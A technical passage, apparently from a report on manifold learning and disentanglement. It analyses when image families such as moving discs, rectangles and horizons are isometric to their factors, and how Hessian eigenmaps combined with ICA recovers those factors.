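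To get finite distances, Donoho and Grimes smooth every image with a Gaussian of width h, measure lengths on the smoothed manifold, and let h shrink towards zero. The lengths still grow, in proportion to 1/√h. For example, moving the disc by one radius takes a path of length about 3 at h = 0.1, 9.4 at h = 0.01 and 30 at h = 0.001. Because all paths grow at the same rate, they divide each length by the length of the path between two chosen landmark images. This ratio has a finite limit, which they call the renormalised distance. Digital pictures have limited resolution and so resemble blurred ones, and the growing factor would only enlarge Isomap's output.

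### The boundary formula

When a black object moves on a white background, only the pixels near its outline change. The limit therefore depends on the outline alone. At each point b of the boundary ∂B, let n be the unit vector pointing straight out of the object, and let ν_i be the velocity of that boundary point as factor i increases. Donoho and Grimes prove that path lengths in the limit come from the metric

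g_ij = ∫ ⟨n, ν_i⟩ ⟨n, ν_j⟩ db,

where the integral runs once around ∂B. The matrix g does the work of JᵀJ for images that have no Jacobian. The dot product ⟨n, ν_i⟩ measures how fast the edge advances at right angles to itself. Movement along the edge leaves the picture unchanged and contributes nothing.

The proof starts from the rate at which the blurred image changes. This rate forms a ridge along the boundary, with width about h and height proportional to ⟨n, ν⟩/h. Its squared length is a double integral over pairs of boundary points, weighted by a Gaussian function of the distance between them. For small h, only pairs of nearly coinciding points contribute, and the double integral reduces to a single integral of ⟨n, ν⟩² multiplied by a constant divided by h. Dividing by the landmark length removes that factor.

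For the disc, the boundary point at angle ω has n = (cos ω, sin ω). Moving the disc right gives every boundary point the velocity ν₁ = (1, 0), and moving it up gives ν₂ = (0, 1). Therefore

g₁₁ = ∫ cos²ω dω = π,

g₂₂ = ∫ sin²ω dω = π,

g₁₂ = ∫ cos ω sin ω dω = 0.

The metric is π times the identity at every position of the disc. If the permitted positions form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the shortest path between two images slides the disc in a straight line. The distance along the manifold is then proportional to the distance between the centres, so isometry holds.

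### Families that match their parameters

The argument for the disc also works for any shape that looks the same after a quarter turn, including the white square. Four boundary points a quarter turn apart have the normals n, n⊥, −n and −n⊥, and for a velocity v their squared dot products add up to 2‖v‖². The integral is therefore half the perimeter times ‖v‖², whatever the direction of v. Vin de Silva, one of Isomap's inventors, pointed out to Donoho and Grimes that symmetry under a third of a turn, or any smaller fraction, is enough, because the velocities of equal length form an ellipse, and an ellipse with that symmetry is a circle.

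Without such symmetry, the metric is still constant as the object slides, so the manifold is flat, but the horizontal and vertical positions are no longer isometric coordinates. For a bar 4 units long and 1 unit wide, lying along the upward diagonal, the formula gives g₁₁ = g₂₂ = 5 and g₁₂ = −3. Moving the bar across its length covers twice as much distance on the manifold as moving it equally far along its length. If the bar's positions fill a square evenly, the points that Isomap reconstructs spread most in the direction across the bar, so the two coordinates are multiples of z1 − z2 and z1 + z2. Each mixes the horizontal and vertical positions equally, even though the manifold is flat.

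Donoho and Grimes prove isometry for several more families:

- **Pivoting.** A rigid object turns about a fixed point on its outline, and distance along the manifold is proportional to the angle, for differences of less than half a turn. This is a mild test, since every one-parameter family is flat, as Trosset and Büyükbaş note. What the result adds is that the angle itself, and not some distorted version of it, has a constant scale.
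- **Ears and fingers.** Wedges attached to a disc rotate independently about its centre but may not overlap. If each wedge runs from radius 1 to radius 2, the formula gives 14/3 times the identity.
- **Several discs in a fixed order.** The discs stay in single file along a line, for example, or each keeps to its own column. The order also settles which disc is which, because swapping two identical discs leaves the picture unchanged.
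- **Horizons.** The area below a curve is black, and the curve is a weighted sum of fixed orthonormal functions. The weights are the factors, and there can be any number of them.
- **Cartoon faces.** Pairs of horizons form the brows, eyes and mouth of a face, and the factors control the shapes of these curves.
- **Films of a moving disc.** Each film counts as a single data point, and the factors are the weights that describe the disc's path over time.

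The horizon and face results depend on how the pictures are blurred. For horizons, Donoho and Grimes blur only vertically, which gives g_ij = ∫ ψ_i(u) ψ_j(u) du, and this is the identity because the functions ψ_i are orthonormal. A camera blurs in every direction, so the boundary formula applies instead. For a straight horizon with height z1 and tilt z2, scaled so that the curve is z1 + z2·√3(2u − 1) for u between 0 and 1, that formula gives the identity divided by √(1 + 12·z2²). Raising a tilted line moves its edge less far at right angles to itself, so the same change in height gives a shorter length. At a tilt of 30 degrees, lengths are about 7 per cent shorter than for a level horizon.

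Donoho and Grimes mention that different ways of blurring might give different answers, but say that this did not happen in the cases they had studied. It seems to happen here. Gentle horizons remain close to isometric, but exact isometry requires the vertical blur.

### What a match gives the learner

Donoho and Grimes also ran the published Isomap code on 100 images of the disc, each 64 by 64 pixels, with the disc placed at random in the frame. They linked each image to its seven nearest neighbours. Isomap recovered the layout of the disc's centres almost perfectly, and most of the visible errors were where there were few images, such as one corner of the frame.

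For the plot, Donoho and Grimes rotated and scaled Isomap's output to fit the known positions as closely as possible. This is a fair test of their theorem, which guarantees recovery only up to a rigid motion and a scale. A user without labels could not have done this, because finding the best rotation requires the known positions. If a learner's coordinates are the true ones rotated by an unknown angle, the MCC can be anywhere between 0.71 and 1.

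The principal axes don't remove this uncertainty when the disc's positions fill a square evenly. The positions then have the same spread in every direction, so the direction of the axes depends on chance variation in the sample. In a frame twice as wide as it is high, the greatest spread is horizontal, so with enough images the axes would line up with the true horizontal and vertical directions.

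Horizon images show that the rotation can matter. Suppose that the curve is a wave, written as z1·√2 sin(2πu) + z2·√2 cos(2πu). Measuring the wave from a point an eighth of a cycle further along gives a different orthonormal sine and cosine, with weights rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs of weights are isometric coordinates for the same images, so the geometry gives no reason to prefer either.

In another run, Donoho and Grimes pivoted the disc about a point on its rim, and the output, once rotated and scaled, matched the circle on which the centre moves. This is weaker evidence than it looks if the angles go all the way round, because any closed loop of images would then have come out as a ring. Trosset and Büyükbaş applied classical scaling to 200 evenly spaced points on a closed curve, using distances along the curve. A thin rectangle and a circle with the same perimeter gave identical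 distances, so both came out as a circle.

### Two discs that may not overlap

Isometry can fail even when the metric is a constant multiple of the identity everywhere. Suppose two discs of radius 1 can move freely but cannot overlap. The four factors are the coordinates of their centres, and the metric is π times the identity. But the centres must stay at least 2 apart, which leaves a hole in the four-dimensional parameter space.

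Suppose that the discs start side by side, with centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and finish one above the other, with centres at (0, −1) and (0, 1). The straight line between these two points in parameter space has length 2, but halfway along it the centres would be only 1.4 apart, so the discs would overlap. The shortest permitted route moves each centre along a quarter circle and has length 2.22. Isomap uses this length as the distance, so it places the two images about 11 per cent too far apart relative to pairs joined by a permitted straight line. The ban on overlap also makes the factors dependent, so a method that relies on independence would have trouble with the same images.

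Their earlier paper, *Hessian eigenmaps* (Donoho and Grimes, 2003), shows how badly such a hole can distort Isomap's output. They sampled 600 points from a rolled-up sheet with a rectangle cut out of the middle. Isomap enlarged the hole and warped the area around it, whereas their method, which needs only local isometry, recovered the sheet almost perfectly.

Trosset and Büyükbaş object to calling this a failure. They show that the route lengths in Isomap's second step converge to the true distances along the manifold whether or not the parameter space is convex. They argue that Isomap is meant to represent those distances as faithfully as a flat space allows, and that the enlarged hole is part of a faithful representation. That is a reasonable defence of Isomap as a way to display data. In disentanglement, however, the goal is to recover the parameters, which Isomap distorts here.

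### Rectangles that change width and height

For rectangles with a fixed centre, the geometry itself is the obstacle. Let the half-width be a and the half-height b, each between 1/2 and 2. Increasing a moves the two vertical edges, each of length 2b, outwards at unit speed, so g₁₁ = 4b. In the same way g₂₂ = 4a. No edge moves in both cases, so g₁₂ = 0. Up to a constant factor,

g = diag(b, a).

Donoho and Grimes observe that this matrix depends on a and b, and conclude that the manifold is not flat. The conclusion is correct, but it needs another step. The metric of polar coordinates also varies from point to point, and yet they describe an ordinary flat plane. To rule out every possible choice of coordinates one needs a quantity that doesn't depend on the choice. Gauss found one in 1827, now called the Gaussian curvature. A surface is flat exactly when it is zero everywhere. For a metric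 diag(E, G), it is

K = −1/(2√(EG)) · [ ∂/∂a( (∂G/∂a)/√(EG) ) + ∂/∂b( (∂E/∂b)/√(EG) ) ].

With E = b and G = a, both inner derivatives equal 1 and √(EG) = √(ab), so

K = −1/(2√(ab)) · [ ∂/∂a (ab)^(−1/2) + ∂/∂b (ab)^(−1/2) ]

= 1/(4ab) · (1/a + 1/b)

= (a + b)/(4a²b²).

This curvature is positive for every rectangle. It is 1/2 when a = b = 1 and rises to 4 for the smallest square in the family. (The same formula gives zero for polar coordinates.) So no pair of parameters gives isometric coordinates, including width and height or size and aspect ratio. The same test shows that the family of straight horizons under a round blur is also curved, with K = 6 when the horizon is level.

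The total curvature of the family of rectangles is exactly 1, whatever the units of length, compared with 4π, or about 12.6, for a full sphere. The part of the globe north of latitude 57 degrees has the same total curvature as the rectangles. A flat map of that region with correct distances from the pole stretches its outer edge by about 6 per cent. Isomap would probably distort the rectangles by a similar amount, which is small enough to miss in a plot, so an Isomap plot that looks undistorted does not establish that the family is isometric.

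A flat manifold in the space of images can bend in more than one direction at each point. The moving disc's manifold, for example, bends whichever way the disc moves and is still flat. Trosset and Büyükbaş conclude from the curvature condition that no manifold more complicated than a rolled-up sheet allows recovery of its parameters, because a flat manifold can bend in only one direction at each point. That is true of surfaces in three-dimensional space, but the space of images has more dimensions. The families on Donoho and Grimes's list are therefore more varied than the rolled-up sheets common in the literature on Isomap.

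### Jointed fingers and hidden edges

Images of a finger with several joints do not have the geometry of their parameters, for a reason that applies to many real objects, including arms and legs. Donoho and Grimes describe three thin rods of equal length joined end to end, where the factors are the directions in which the rods point. If the first rod turns while the other two keep their directions, it carries them along. When the finger is straight, the two outer rods move sideways and change many pixels. When they are at right angles to the first rod, they slide along their own length and change almost none. The boundary formula gives a value of g₁₁ seven times as large in the straight position as in the bent one. Better coordinates cannot remove this dependence, since the image manifold of even a two-rod finger has positive curvature where the finger is straight.

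Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, also breaks isometry. Suppose two black discs overlap, with their centres 1 apart. A third of each outline lies inside the other disc and contributes nothing to the integral. The integral is now 1.66 for moving one disc along the line of centres and 2.53 for moving it at right angles to that line. Both values were π before the discs met. Wakin and colleagues describe a more serious problem in images of solid objects. As a cube rotates, a face comes into view at a particular angle, and the approximate tangent planes just before and just after that angle are different. A learner's assumption that the generator is smooth fails at every such angle.

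### A different distance between images

All these results assume that the difference between two images is measured pixel by pixel. Hegde, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2016), in *Learning Manifolds in the Wild*, argue that with this distance local isometry fails for all but the simplest families, and that this is one reason manifold methods have had little success on real photographs. They somewhat understate the positive results, which include hands and faces as well as single moving objects. But those results are for black shapes on white backgrounds, and photographs have texture, shadows and clutter.

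Their remedy is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to rearrange the brightness of one image into that of the other, where work is the amount of brightness times the distance it moves. When an image slides, the work per unit of brightness equals the distance it slid. They prove that under this distance the set of translations of any greyscale image is isometric to the set of its positions, as long as an empty margin keeps the picture inside the frame. This solves the problem of the tilted bar, for which pixel distance favours the diagonals.

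The same idea removes the curvature of the rectangles. Hamm, Henscheid and Kang (2022), in *Wassmap*, replace pixel distance in Isomap with a closely related transport distance, in which the cost grows with the square of the distance travelled. They first scale each image to the same total brightness, so a larger rectangle is fainter. For two rectangles with a common centre, their formula gives a squared distance of

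((a − a′)² + (b − b′)²)/3,

which is proportional to the squared distance between the parameters. With pixel distance this family has no isometric coordinates at all, and with transport distance the half-width and half-height are isometric coordinates. Whether a family of images is flat is therefore a fact about the images together with a chosen distance, and someone has to choose the distance before looking for the factors. Even then, Hamm and colleagues guarantee recovery only up to a rigid motion, so their method may still return two mixtures of width and height.

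## Recovering factors by local isometry and non-Gaussianity

Methods that rely only on distances leave a rotation undetermined, and linear ICA can find that rotation when the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. Horan and colleagues combine the two approaches. They assume that the generator is a local isometry, perhaps after changes to the factors that ICA can undo, and prove that a learner with unlimited images can then recover each factor separately without labels.

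### Why two isometries differ only by a rigid motion

Suppose that two generators g and g′ trace out the same manifold and that both are local isometries. The map h = g′⁻¹∘g turns the factors of one into the factors of the other. Since g = g′∘h, the Jacobians satisfy J = J′K, where K is the Jacobian of h. Therefore

I = JᵀJ = Kᵀ(J′ᵀJ′)K = KᵀK,

so K is a rotation or reflection matrix at every point. In principle it could be a different rotation at each point. A variant of a theorem that Liouville proved in 1850 rules this out, and Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof. The idea is to write h_i for column i of K and h_ik for its derivative with respect to factor k. The dot product h_i·h_j is constant, so differentiating it gives

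h_ik·h_j = −h_jk·h_i.

The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so h_jk = h_kj. If we apply the rule three times, swapping the order each time, we get the original expression with its sign reversed, so h_ik·h_j = 0 for all i, j and k. The columns h_j span the whole space, so every h_ik is zero and K is constant. On a connected region, h is therefore a single rigid motion.

The radius-dependent rotations behind the impossibility results fail this test. They preserve area, but they turn neighbouring rings by different angles and so shear the region between them. In the earlier example, the rotation falls from 90 degrees at a distance of 0.2 from the centre to zero at 0.5. If it falls at a steady rate, a short step outwards from 0.35 becomes 2.1 times as long in the new coordinates.

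Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that when the data have only as many dimensions as there are factors, a locally isometric generator is a rigid motion, so nothing nonlinear is left to learn. This problem doesn't arise for images because thousands of pixel dimensions give a two-dimensional surface room to bend without stretching.

### The symmetries of a square and of a Gaussian

The remaining rigid motions must also keep the factors independent. Suppose the white square's positions are uniform and measured from the centre of the frame. Tilting the axes makes the coordinates dependent, as it did for the diagonal coordinates. Only the eight symmetries of a square, which are four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and four reflections, keep them independent. These map (z1, z2) to (±z1, ±z2) or (±z2, ±z1), so they at most swap the two positions and reverse their directions, which is harmless.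 With d factors on a cube, the 2ᵈ·d! such symmetries (48 for three factors) are harmless too.

A round Gaussian is unchanged by any rotation, so its factors cannot be identified, as in linear ICA. Local isometry helps when the variances differ, because it fixes the same unit of length for all factors. If two independent Gaussian factors have variances 4 and 1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates a covariance of 1.5, so a learner that kept track of lengths could reject that rotation. The method of Horan and colleagues discards the lengths, so it needs non-Gaussian factors even in this case.

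### Hessian eigenmaps

Horan and colleagues use Hessian eigenmaps, also called Hessian locally linear embedding (HLLE), to find isometric coordinates. Donoho and Grimes tested this method on the sheet with a hole. HLLE works with functions on the manifold, which assign a number to each image. Examples are the white square's horizontal position and its distance from the centre of the frame.

If z1 and z2 are isometric coordinates, any function of the form a + b·z1 + c·z2 has zero second derivatives everywhere. Donoho and Grimes measure how far a function f is from this by

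H(f) = ∫ ‖Hess f‖² dm,

where Hess f is the matrix of second derivatives, ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and the integral averages over the manifold. They prove that if the parameter region is connected, the functions with H(f) = 0 are exactly the constants, the isometric coordinates and their weighted sums. Connectedness matters. If the white square appeared only in the left third or the right third of the frame, a function equal to 0 for the left images and 1 for the right images would also have zero second derivatives.

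A learner doesn't know z1 and z2, so it can't differentiate with respect to them, but it can use any perpendicular axes in the plane tangent to the manifold at each image. Donoho and Grimes show that this gives the same sum of squares. They compare two paths on the manifold that leave an image in the same direction. One is the shortest path, and the other is a straight line in the tangent plane with each point moved to the closest point on the manifold. Both paths initially bend only at right angles to the manifold, so after a short distance t the gap between them is negligible compared with t². The second derivative of f at the image is therefore the same along both.

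With M images and d factors, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. For each image, find the k nearest images by pixel distance.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest spread, to each neighbourhood. The first d components give every neighbour its tangent coordinates u1, …, ud.
3. Build an estimator of second derivatives for each neighbourhood. For two factors, form a matrix with a row for each neighbour and the columns 1, u1, u2, u1², u2² and u1·u2. Working from left to right, make the columns perpendicular and of unit length. The last three, transposed, form a matrix H_i, which turns the values of f at the neighbours into estimates of its second derivatives. It returns zero for any linear f, because those three columns are perpendicular to the first three.
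4. Add up H_iᵀH_i over all neighbourhoods, which gives one M × M matrix H. For a list f of M values, fᵀHf is the sum of all the squared estimates.
5. Find the d + 1 eigenvectors of H with the smallest eigenvalues and discard the constant one. The entries of the other d eigenvectors for image i are its coordinates y_i.
6. Run fastICA, a standard algorithm for linear ICA, on these coordinates.

Each neighbourhood needs at least as many members as the matrix in step 3 has columns. *A new locally linear embedding scheme in light of Hessian eigenmap* (2021) gives this as k ≥ 1 + d + d(d + 1)/2, so two factors need at least 6 neighbours and ten need at least 66.

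Step 5 recovers the factors only up to a linear map, because H assigns the value zero to z1, to z2 and to every weighted sum of them. The eigenvector routine can therefore return any perpendicular set of vectors from this space, not necessarily z1 and z2. It gives them all the same length, which erases the true proportions. In *Manifold Learning*, Goldberg, Zakai and colleagues (2008) show a closely related method turning a strip six times as long as it is wide into roughly a square. Donoho and Grimes add a final step that restores the proportions from one neighbourhood, leaving only a rigid motion undetermined. Horan and colleagues omit this step, which does no harm because fastICA equalises the variances anyway.

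For independent factors, the output of step 5 is a rotation of the factors, each scaled to unit variance. fastICA searches for projections u = wᵀy that put the average of some nonlinear function G(u) as far as possible from its value for a Gaussian. With G(u) = u⁴, this is the kurtosis search from the linear case. On the 3,000 white-square images, HLLE alone returned mixtures of the two positions, and fastICA then separated the positions almost perfectly.

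### The theorem and what it allows

Theorem 1 of Horan and colleagues concerns images x = g(z) with independent factors z. It makes three assumptions:

- the support of the factors, meaning the set of values they can take, is connected;
- the same images have another description x = g₂(s), where g₂ is a local isometry and s = A·f(z) for some matrix A and some function f that acts on each factor separately;
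- f(z) is sufficiently non-Gaussian, which means that linear ICA could recover it from any linear mixture, given infinitely many samples.

Under these assumptions, as the number of samples goes to infinity, HLLE followed by fastICA finds a representation in which each coordinate is a function of one true factor. (A and f must also be invertible, although the theorem does not state this.)

The proof combines two existing results. Donoho and Grimes showed that HLLE recovers the isometric coordinates s up to a linear map, so its output is B·s + b for some matrix B and vector b. Substituting s = A·f(z) gives BA·f(z) + b, a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian variables, from which fastICA recovers the entries of f(z) up to order and scale.

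The matrix A makes the theorem cover the tilted bar, for which Isomap returned multiples of z1 − z2 and z1 + z2. The bar's metric has diagonal entries 5 and off-diagonal entries −3, and the matrix

A = (1/√2) · [ 3 −1 ; −1 3 ]

satisfies AᵀA = [ 5 −3 ; −3 5 ]. So s = Az is a pair of isometric coordinates. If the bar's positions fill a square, they fill a rhombus when plotted as s, and ICA can read the horizontal and vertical directions off its edges.

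The function f lets each factor have its own scale. In a second set of images, Horan and colleagues varied the white square's colour and its position along a diagonal. Changing the colour altered the images much more than moving the square did. The original factors therefore did not give a local isometry, but rescaled ones did. HLLE with ICA reached an MCC of 0.997. Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that uses a different matrix of neighbour relations, reached only 0.503 with the same ICA step.

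Goldberg and colleagues offer a likely explanation. On a strip of length L and width 1, the ideal version of Laplacian eigenmaps uses waves along the two sides as coordinates, starting with the slowest. If L is more than 2, the two slowest waves both run along the strip's length, so both learned coordinates depend on the same factor. They can then match that factor almost perfectly and the other not at all, which gives an MCC of about 0.5. In theory, HLLE avoids this because both factors have H(f) = 0, whatever their lengths.

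Horan and colleagues add two families to those of Donoho and Grimes. One is aligned faces whose factors are the colours of the hair, eyes and mouth, and the other is gene expression data in which each factor activates its own set of genes. In both, JᵀJ is diagonal, and they rescale each factor to make JᵀJ the identity. This works because the response to each factor depends on that factor alone. It would not work for the rectangles with varying width and height, whose metric diag(b, a) is also diagonal, because their manifold is curved and no choice of A and f satisfies the theorem.

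### A gap in the proof

Horan and colleagues cite Donoho and Grimes for the claim that the matrix H converges to the continuous operator behind H(f) as the number of images grows. Donoho and Grimes proved that the continuous operator identifies the isometric coordinates, but not that a matrix built from samples converges to it. Goldberg and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2008, 13 years before Horan and colleagues published their theorem.

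The gap is probably not fatal. Goldberg and colleagues expect convergence if the images contain no noise and the neighbourhoods shrink while the number of images in each one grows. They also credit Huo and Smith with proving convergence for local tangent space alignment, the related method that turned the strip into a square. *On Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction, Linear Smoothing and Autoencoding* (2018) proves that local tangent space alignment and HLLE are equivalent.

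Noise is a more serious problem, and collecting more images does not solve it. If every image carries noise of a fixed size, neighbourhoods cannot shrink to zero, because those smaller than the noise no longer look like flat patches. The estimated second derivatives of the true coordinates are then nonzero, and a long, thin manifold may collapse. Goldberg and colleagues added Gaussian noise of variance 0.0001 to their strip, and the output became roughly a curve. They report essentially the same result for the other methods in the family, including HLLE.

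### A sharper statement

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, restate the result without reference to an algorithm. Suppose that x = g(z) and x′ = g′(z′) have the same distribution, that g and g′ are local isometries, and that in each model the factors are independent and non-Gaussian with connected support. Then g = g′∘P, where P only reorders the factors and reverses the direction of some of them. The two generators differ by a rigid motion, and linear ICA removes its rotation. Local isometries preserve length, so no change of scale remains.

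This conclusion is stronger than Theorem 1, which recovers each factor only up to a function of that factor, but it requires the true generator itself to be an isometry. It describes which models fit the data, regardless of how a learner finds one, so it does not address convergence.

Buchholz and Schölkopf then ask what happens when the generator is only close to a local isometry. They define a deviation Θ by measuring, at each point, how far the Jacobian and its inverse are from the nearest rotation, and combining these distances over the latent space. A theorem from the study of elastic materials says that if a map's Jacobian is close to some rotation at every point, even a different one each time, then the whole map is close to a single rigid motion. From this they derive

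MCC ≥ 1 − C·Θ²

for small Θ, for a learner that picks the most nearly isometric model that fits the data and then runs linear ICA. Halving the deviation therefore cuts the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter. The constant C depends on the distribution of the factors, so the bound does not translate into a score for a particular dataset. Buchholz and Schölkopf also say that the search for the most isometric model is difficult to carry out in practice.

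The bound is still valuable because some other identifiability results are not robust in this way. For example, if the factors are Gaussian, restricting the generator to piecewise linear functions identifies them up to a linear map. But piecewise linear functions can approximate a radius-dependent rotation arbitrarily closely, so a tiny violation of the assumption can make the recovered factors completely wrong.

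### Eight manifolds of realistic images

Horan and colleagues tested the method on complex images with known factors, which they made with StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into an intermediate code w and generates a realistic picture from w. They generated 300,000 codes and found the principal directions of these codes. For each of eight datasets, they chose two directions with clear and separate meanings. They drew the two coefficients independently and uniformly from within two standard deviations of the mean, kept all the others at their average, and generated 3,000 images.

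The pairs included pose and fur colour for one set of cats, pose and fur pattern for another, viewpoint and colour for cars, viewpoint and illumination for bedrooms, and zoom level and building material for churches.

HLLE has one setting to choose, the number of neighbours k. Horan and colleagues chose it with a local-isometry score that needs no labels. They took the closest 5 per cent of image pairs, rescaled each learned coordinate to best fit the image distances, and calculated the correlation between distances in the images and in the representation. They kept the k with the highest score.

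On the cats that varied in pose and fur colour, HLLE with ICA reached an MCC of 0.97 and a local-isometry score of 0.68. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it, scored 0.39 and 0.12 on the same measures. It was a variant designed to learn codes with few dimensions. Any invertible linear mixture of two independent factors has an MCC of at least 0.5, so the autoencoder's code was nonlinearly related to the factors and no later rotation could have repaired it, even though its reconstructions were good.

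The method separated the factors on all eight manifolds, while the baseline autoencoders did no better overall than PCA. HLLE took about six seconds per manifold and ICA less than one, compared with more than an hour to train an autoencoder.

HLLE gives coordinates only for the images it was run on and can't generate new ones. Horan and colleagues therefore trained what they call a Hessian autoencoder, which has the loss

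Σ_i ‖E(x_i) − y_i‖² + ‖D(y_i) − x_i‖².

The encoder E learns to reproduce the coordinates y_i from HLLE and ICA, and the decoder D learns to draw the image from them. The network also scored 0.97 on the same cats. This shows that an ordinary network can represent the separated factors, although HLLE and ICA did the separating. The network needed about 1,000 training iterations to reach image quality similar to what the plain autoencoder reached in 100.

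### How much the experiments establish

The test images were unusually favourable to the method. StyleGAN2's training includes a penalty that, according to *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), is approximately smallest when the Jacobian from w to the image has perpendicular columns of equal length, and that length is the same everywhere, which makes the map a local isometry up to scale. If the penalty worked perfectly, any two perpendicular directions in the space of codes, including principal directions, would be isometric coordinates for their images. Horan and colleagues cite the penalty to explain why their manifolds are smooth, but it is also a reason to expect their main assumption to hold approximately in these images, whether or not it holds for photographs.

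The meaning of "true factor" in these experiments also comes from the way the images were sampled. Every rotated pair of directions within the same plane of codes would be equally isometric. The method found pose and colour because Horan and colleagues sampled those two coefficients independently and uniformly. If they had sampled the sum and difference of the coefficients that way instead, the method would have returned the sum and difference. This is how the theorem is meant to work, but the experiment can't show that geometry favours the factors that people name. (Their appeal to the Nash–Kuiper theorem, that any manifold has an approximately isometric parameterisation, doesn't show this either.)

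The comparison with autoencoders is weaker than the one with the true factors. Horan and colleagues trained the baselines for 100 iterations and say that further training improved the reconstructions but left the representations largely unchanged. They tuned k for HLLE on each manifold, but for the variational autoencoder they reused a setting that had worked best in an earlier paper. That model failed to reconstruct its inputs on these images, so its poor score is weak evidence about variational autoencoders that train properly. Horan and colleagues don't claim to have tested the baselines exhaustively. They wanted to show that the task isn't trivial, and the results support that.

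All eight manifolds had two factors, which 3,000 images cover densely, like a grid of about 55 by 55. The same spacing would take about 165,000 images for three factors and nearly 500 million for five. Horan and colleagues call this a major limitation, along with the theorem's need for infinite data and the difficulty of running HLLE on millions of images. Donoho and Grimes had already warned that estimates of second derivatives become very noisy when images are sparse.

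A user must also know the number of factors in advance. *A new locally linear embedding scheme in light of Hessian eigenmap* reports that HLLE gives unwanted results if the chosen d is larger than the true dimension. For a collection of photographs, the true dimension is unknown and may be large.

### Later uses

Later theoretical work has mostly relaxed the isometry assumption. Buchholz and Schölkopf allowed small deviations from isometry, and Simon and colleagues required only an orthogonal map and some further conditions. Researchers working with trained networks have tried to build isometry into the training.

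*Disentangled Representation Learning with the Gromov-Monge Gap* (Uscidda, Eyring and colleagues, 2024) adds a geometric penalty to variational autoencoders. Preserving geometry can conflict with these models' other goal, which is to match a fixed distribution over the latent coordinates, usually a Gaussian. For example, no distance-preserving map can turn an evenly filled square into a Gaussian cloud. The penalty therefore applies only to distortion beyond the minimum needed to turn one distribution into the other. On four standard benchmarks, it outperformed other geometric penalties.

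They also say that Horan and colleagues showed disentanglement is always possible when the latent space is locally isometric to the data. This leaves out the non-Gaussianity condition, which models with a Gaussian latent distribution do not meet.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, credit Horan and colleagues with first proposing to combine isometric learning with ICA, and replace HLLE with an ordinary autoencoder. They prove that ICA on the autoencoder's codes approximately recovers independent non-Gaussian factors if the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly and both the true generator and the decoder change local distances by only a small factor. In their experiments, they varied only the weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights that also limits how much the decoder can stretch distances.

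They scored the results for modularity, the degree to which each learned coordinate encodes only one true factor, where 1 is perfect. Averaged over four image datasets, ICA raised the plain autoencoder's score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised models. The gain was smallest on MPI3D, the only dataset of real photographs, where ICA raised the score from 0.42 to 0.44 and one of the specialised models reached 0.51.

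These results seem to conflict with those of Horan and colleagues, who also ran fastICA on the codes of a plain autoencoder and found that it failed. The regularisation and the choice of settings may each explain some of the difference, since Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to select the best version of each model. Their scores show what the recipe can achieve, but a user without labels would have to choose a version some other way.

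Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large network trained on microscope images of cells, to separate the biological effects of switching off a gene from differences between experimental batches. They trained classifiers to tell treated from untreated cells and tested them on batches not used in training. For all six genes, whitening followed by ICA scored higher than whitening alone, by 0.004 to 0.025 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whitening followed by a random rotation always scored lower than ICA, so the particular rotation that ICA found was useful. The true factors behind these images are unknown, so the higher scores are only indirect evidence that ICA recovered them.

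## Weaker geometric conditions that may still single out the factors

The recovery theorem of Horan and colleagues applies only to flat image manifolds, but even images of rectangles with varying width and height form a curved one. Two weaker conditions allow curvature. A conformal map lets the scale vary from point to point, and an orthogonal map requires only that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions. Four families of disc images show where each condition holds.

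### Moving, growing and overlapping discs

Donoho and Grimes calculated the metric of a moving disc. The calculations for the other three families are original to this report and use the same boundary formula, which multiplies the speeds at which two factors move the edge outward and integrates the product around the outline.

A black disc of radius 1 that only moves has the metric π(dx² + dy²), which gives the squared length of a small step, so its generator is an isometry up to scale.

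Now let the radius r vary as well. At the boundary point with angle ω, moving the disc right pushes the edge outwards at speed cos ω, moving it up does so at speed sin ω, and increasing r does so at speed 1. A short piece of the outline has length r dω. Therefore

g_xx = ∫ cos²ω · r dω = πr,

g_yy = ∫ sin²ω · r dω = πr,

g_rr = ∫ r dω = 2πr.

The off-diagonal entries are integrals of cos ω, sin ω or their product around the circle, so they are zero. The metric is

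πr(dx² + dy² + 2dr²).

With ρ = √2·r as the measure of size, all three factors have the same coefficient, so the generator is conformal. Its scale depends on r because a disc with twice the radius has an outline twice as long, so the same shift changes twice as many pixels.

This manifold is curved. If the disc moves only sideways, the curvature formula used for the rectangles, with E = πr and G = 2πr, gives K = 1/(4πr³), which is never zero. The manifold is still curved when the disc also moves vertically, because the images with the disc on one horizontal line form a mirror-symmetric slice of it, and such a slice of a flat manifold would be flat. Hessian eigenmaps therefore has no isometric coordinates to find.

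For the third family, put a disc A of radius 1 in the left half of the frame and a disc B of varying radius r in the right half, so that they never touch. Each outline contributes its own terms:

π(dx_A² + dy_A²) + πr(dx_B² + dy_B² + 2dr²).

The matrix is diagonal, so the generator is orthogonal, but it isn't conformal, even after a separate rescaling of each factor. Moving B counts for twice as much as moving A when B has radius 2, and half as much when B has radius 1/2. Rescaling the positions can't remove this ratio because it depends on r.

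Finally, suppose the two discs in the earlier occlusion example, which have radius 1 and centres 1 apart, lie along the upward diagonal. The earlier values of 1.66 along the line of centres and 2.53 across it then give g_xx = g_yy = 2.09 and g_xy = −0.43 in horizontal and vertical coordinates. Moving the disc right and moving it up change the image in directions about 102 degrees apart, so the generator isn't even orthogonal. g_xy is zero only when the line of centres is horizontal or vertical.

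| Images | Generator | Can a learner recover independent factors? |
|---|---|---|
| One disc moves | Isometry | Yes, if at most one is Gaussian |
| One disc moves and changes size | Conformal, curved manifold | Yes, under similar conditions |
| Two separate discs, one changes size | Orthogonal only | Partial results, or extra assumptions |
| Two overlapping discs | In general not orthogonal | None of these results applies |

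### Conformal generators

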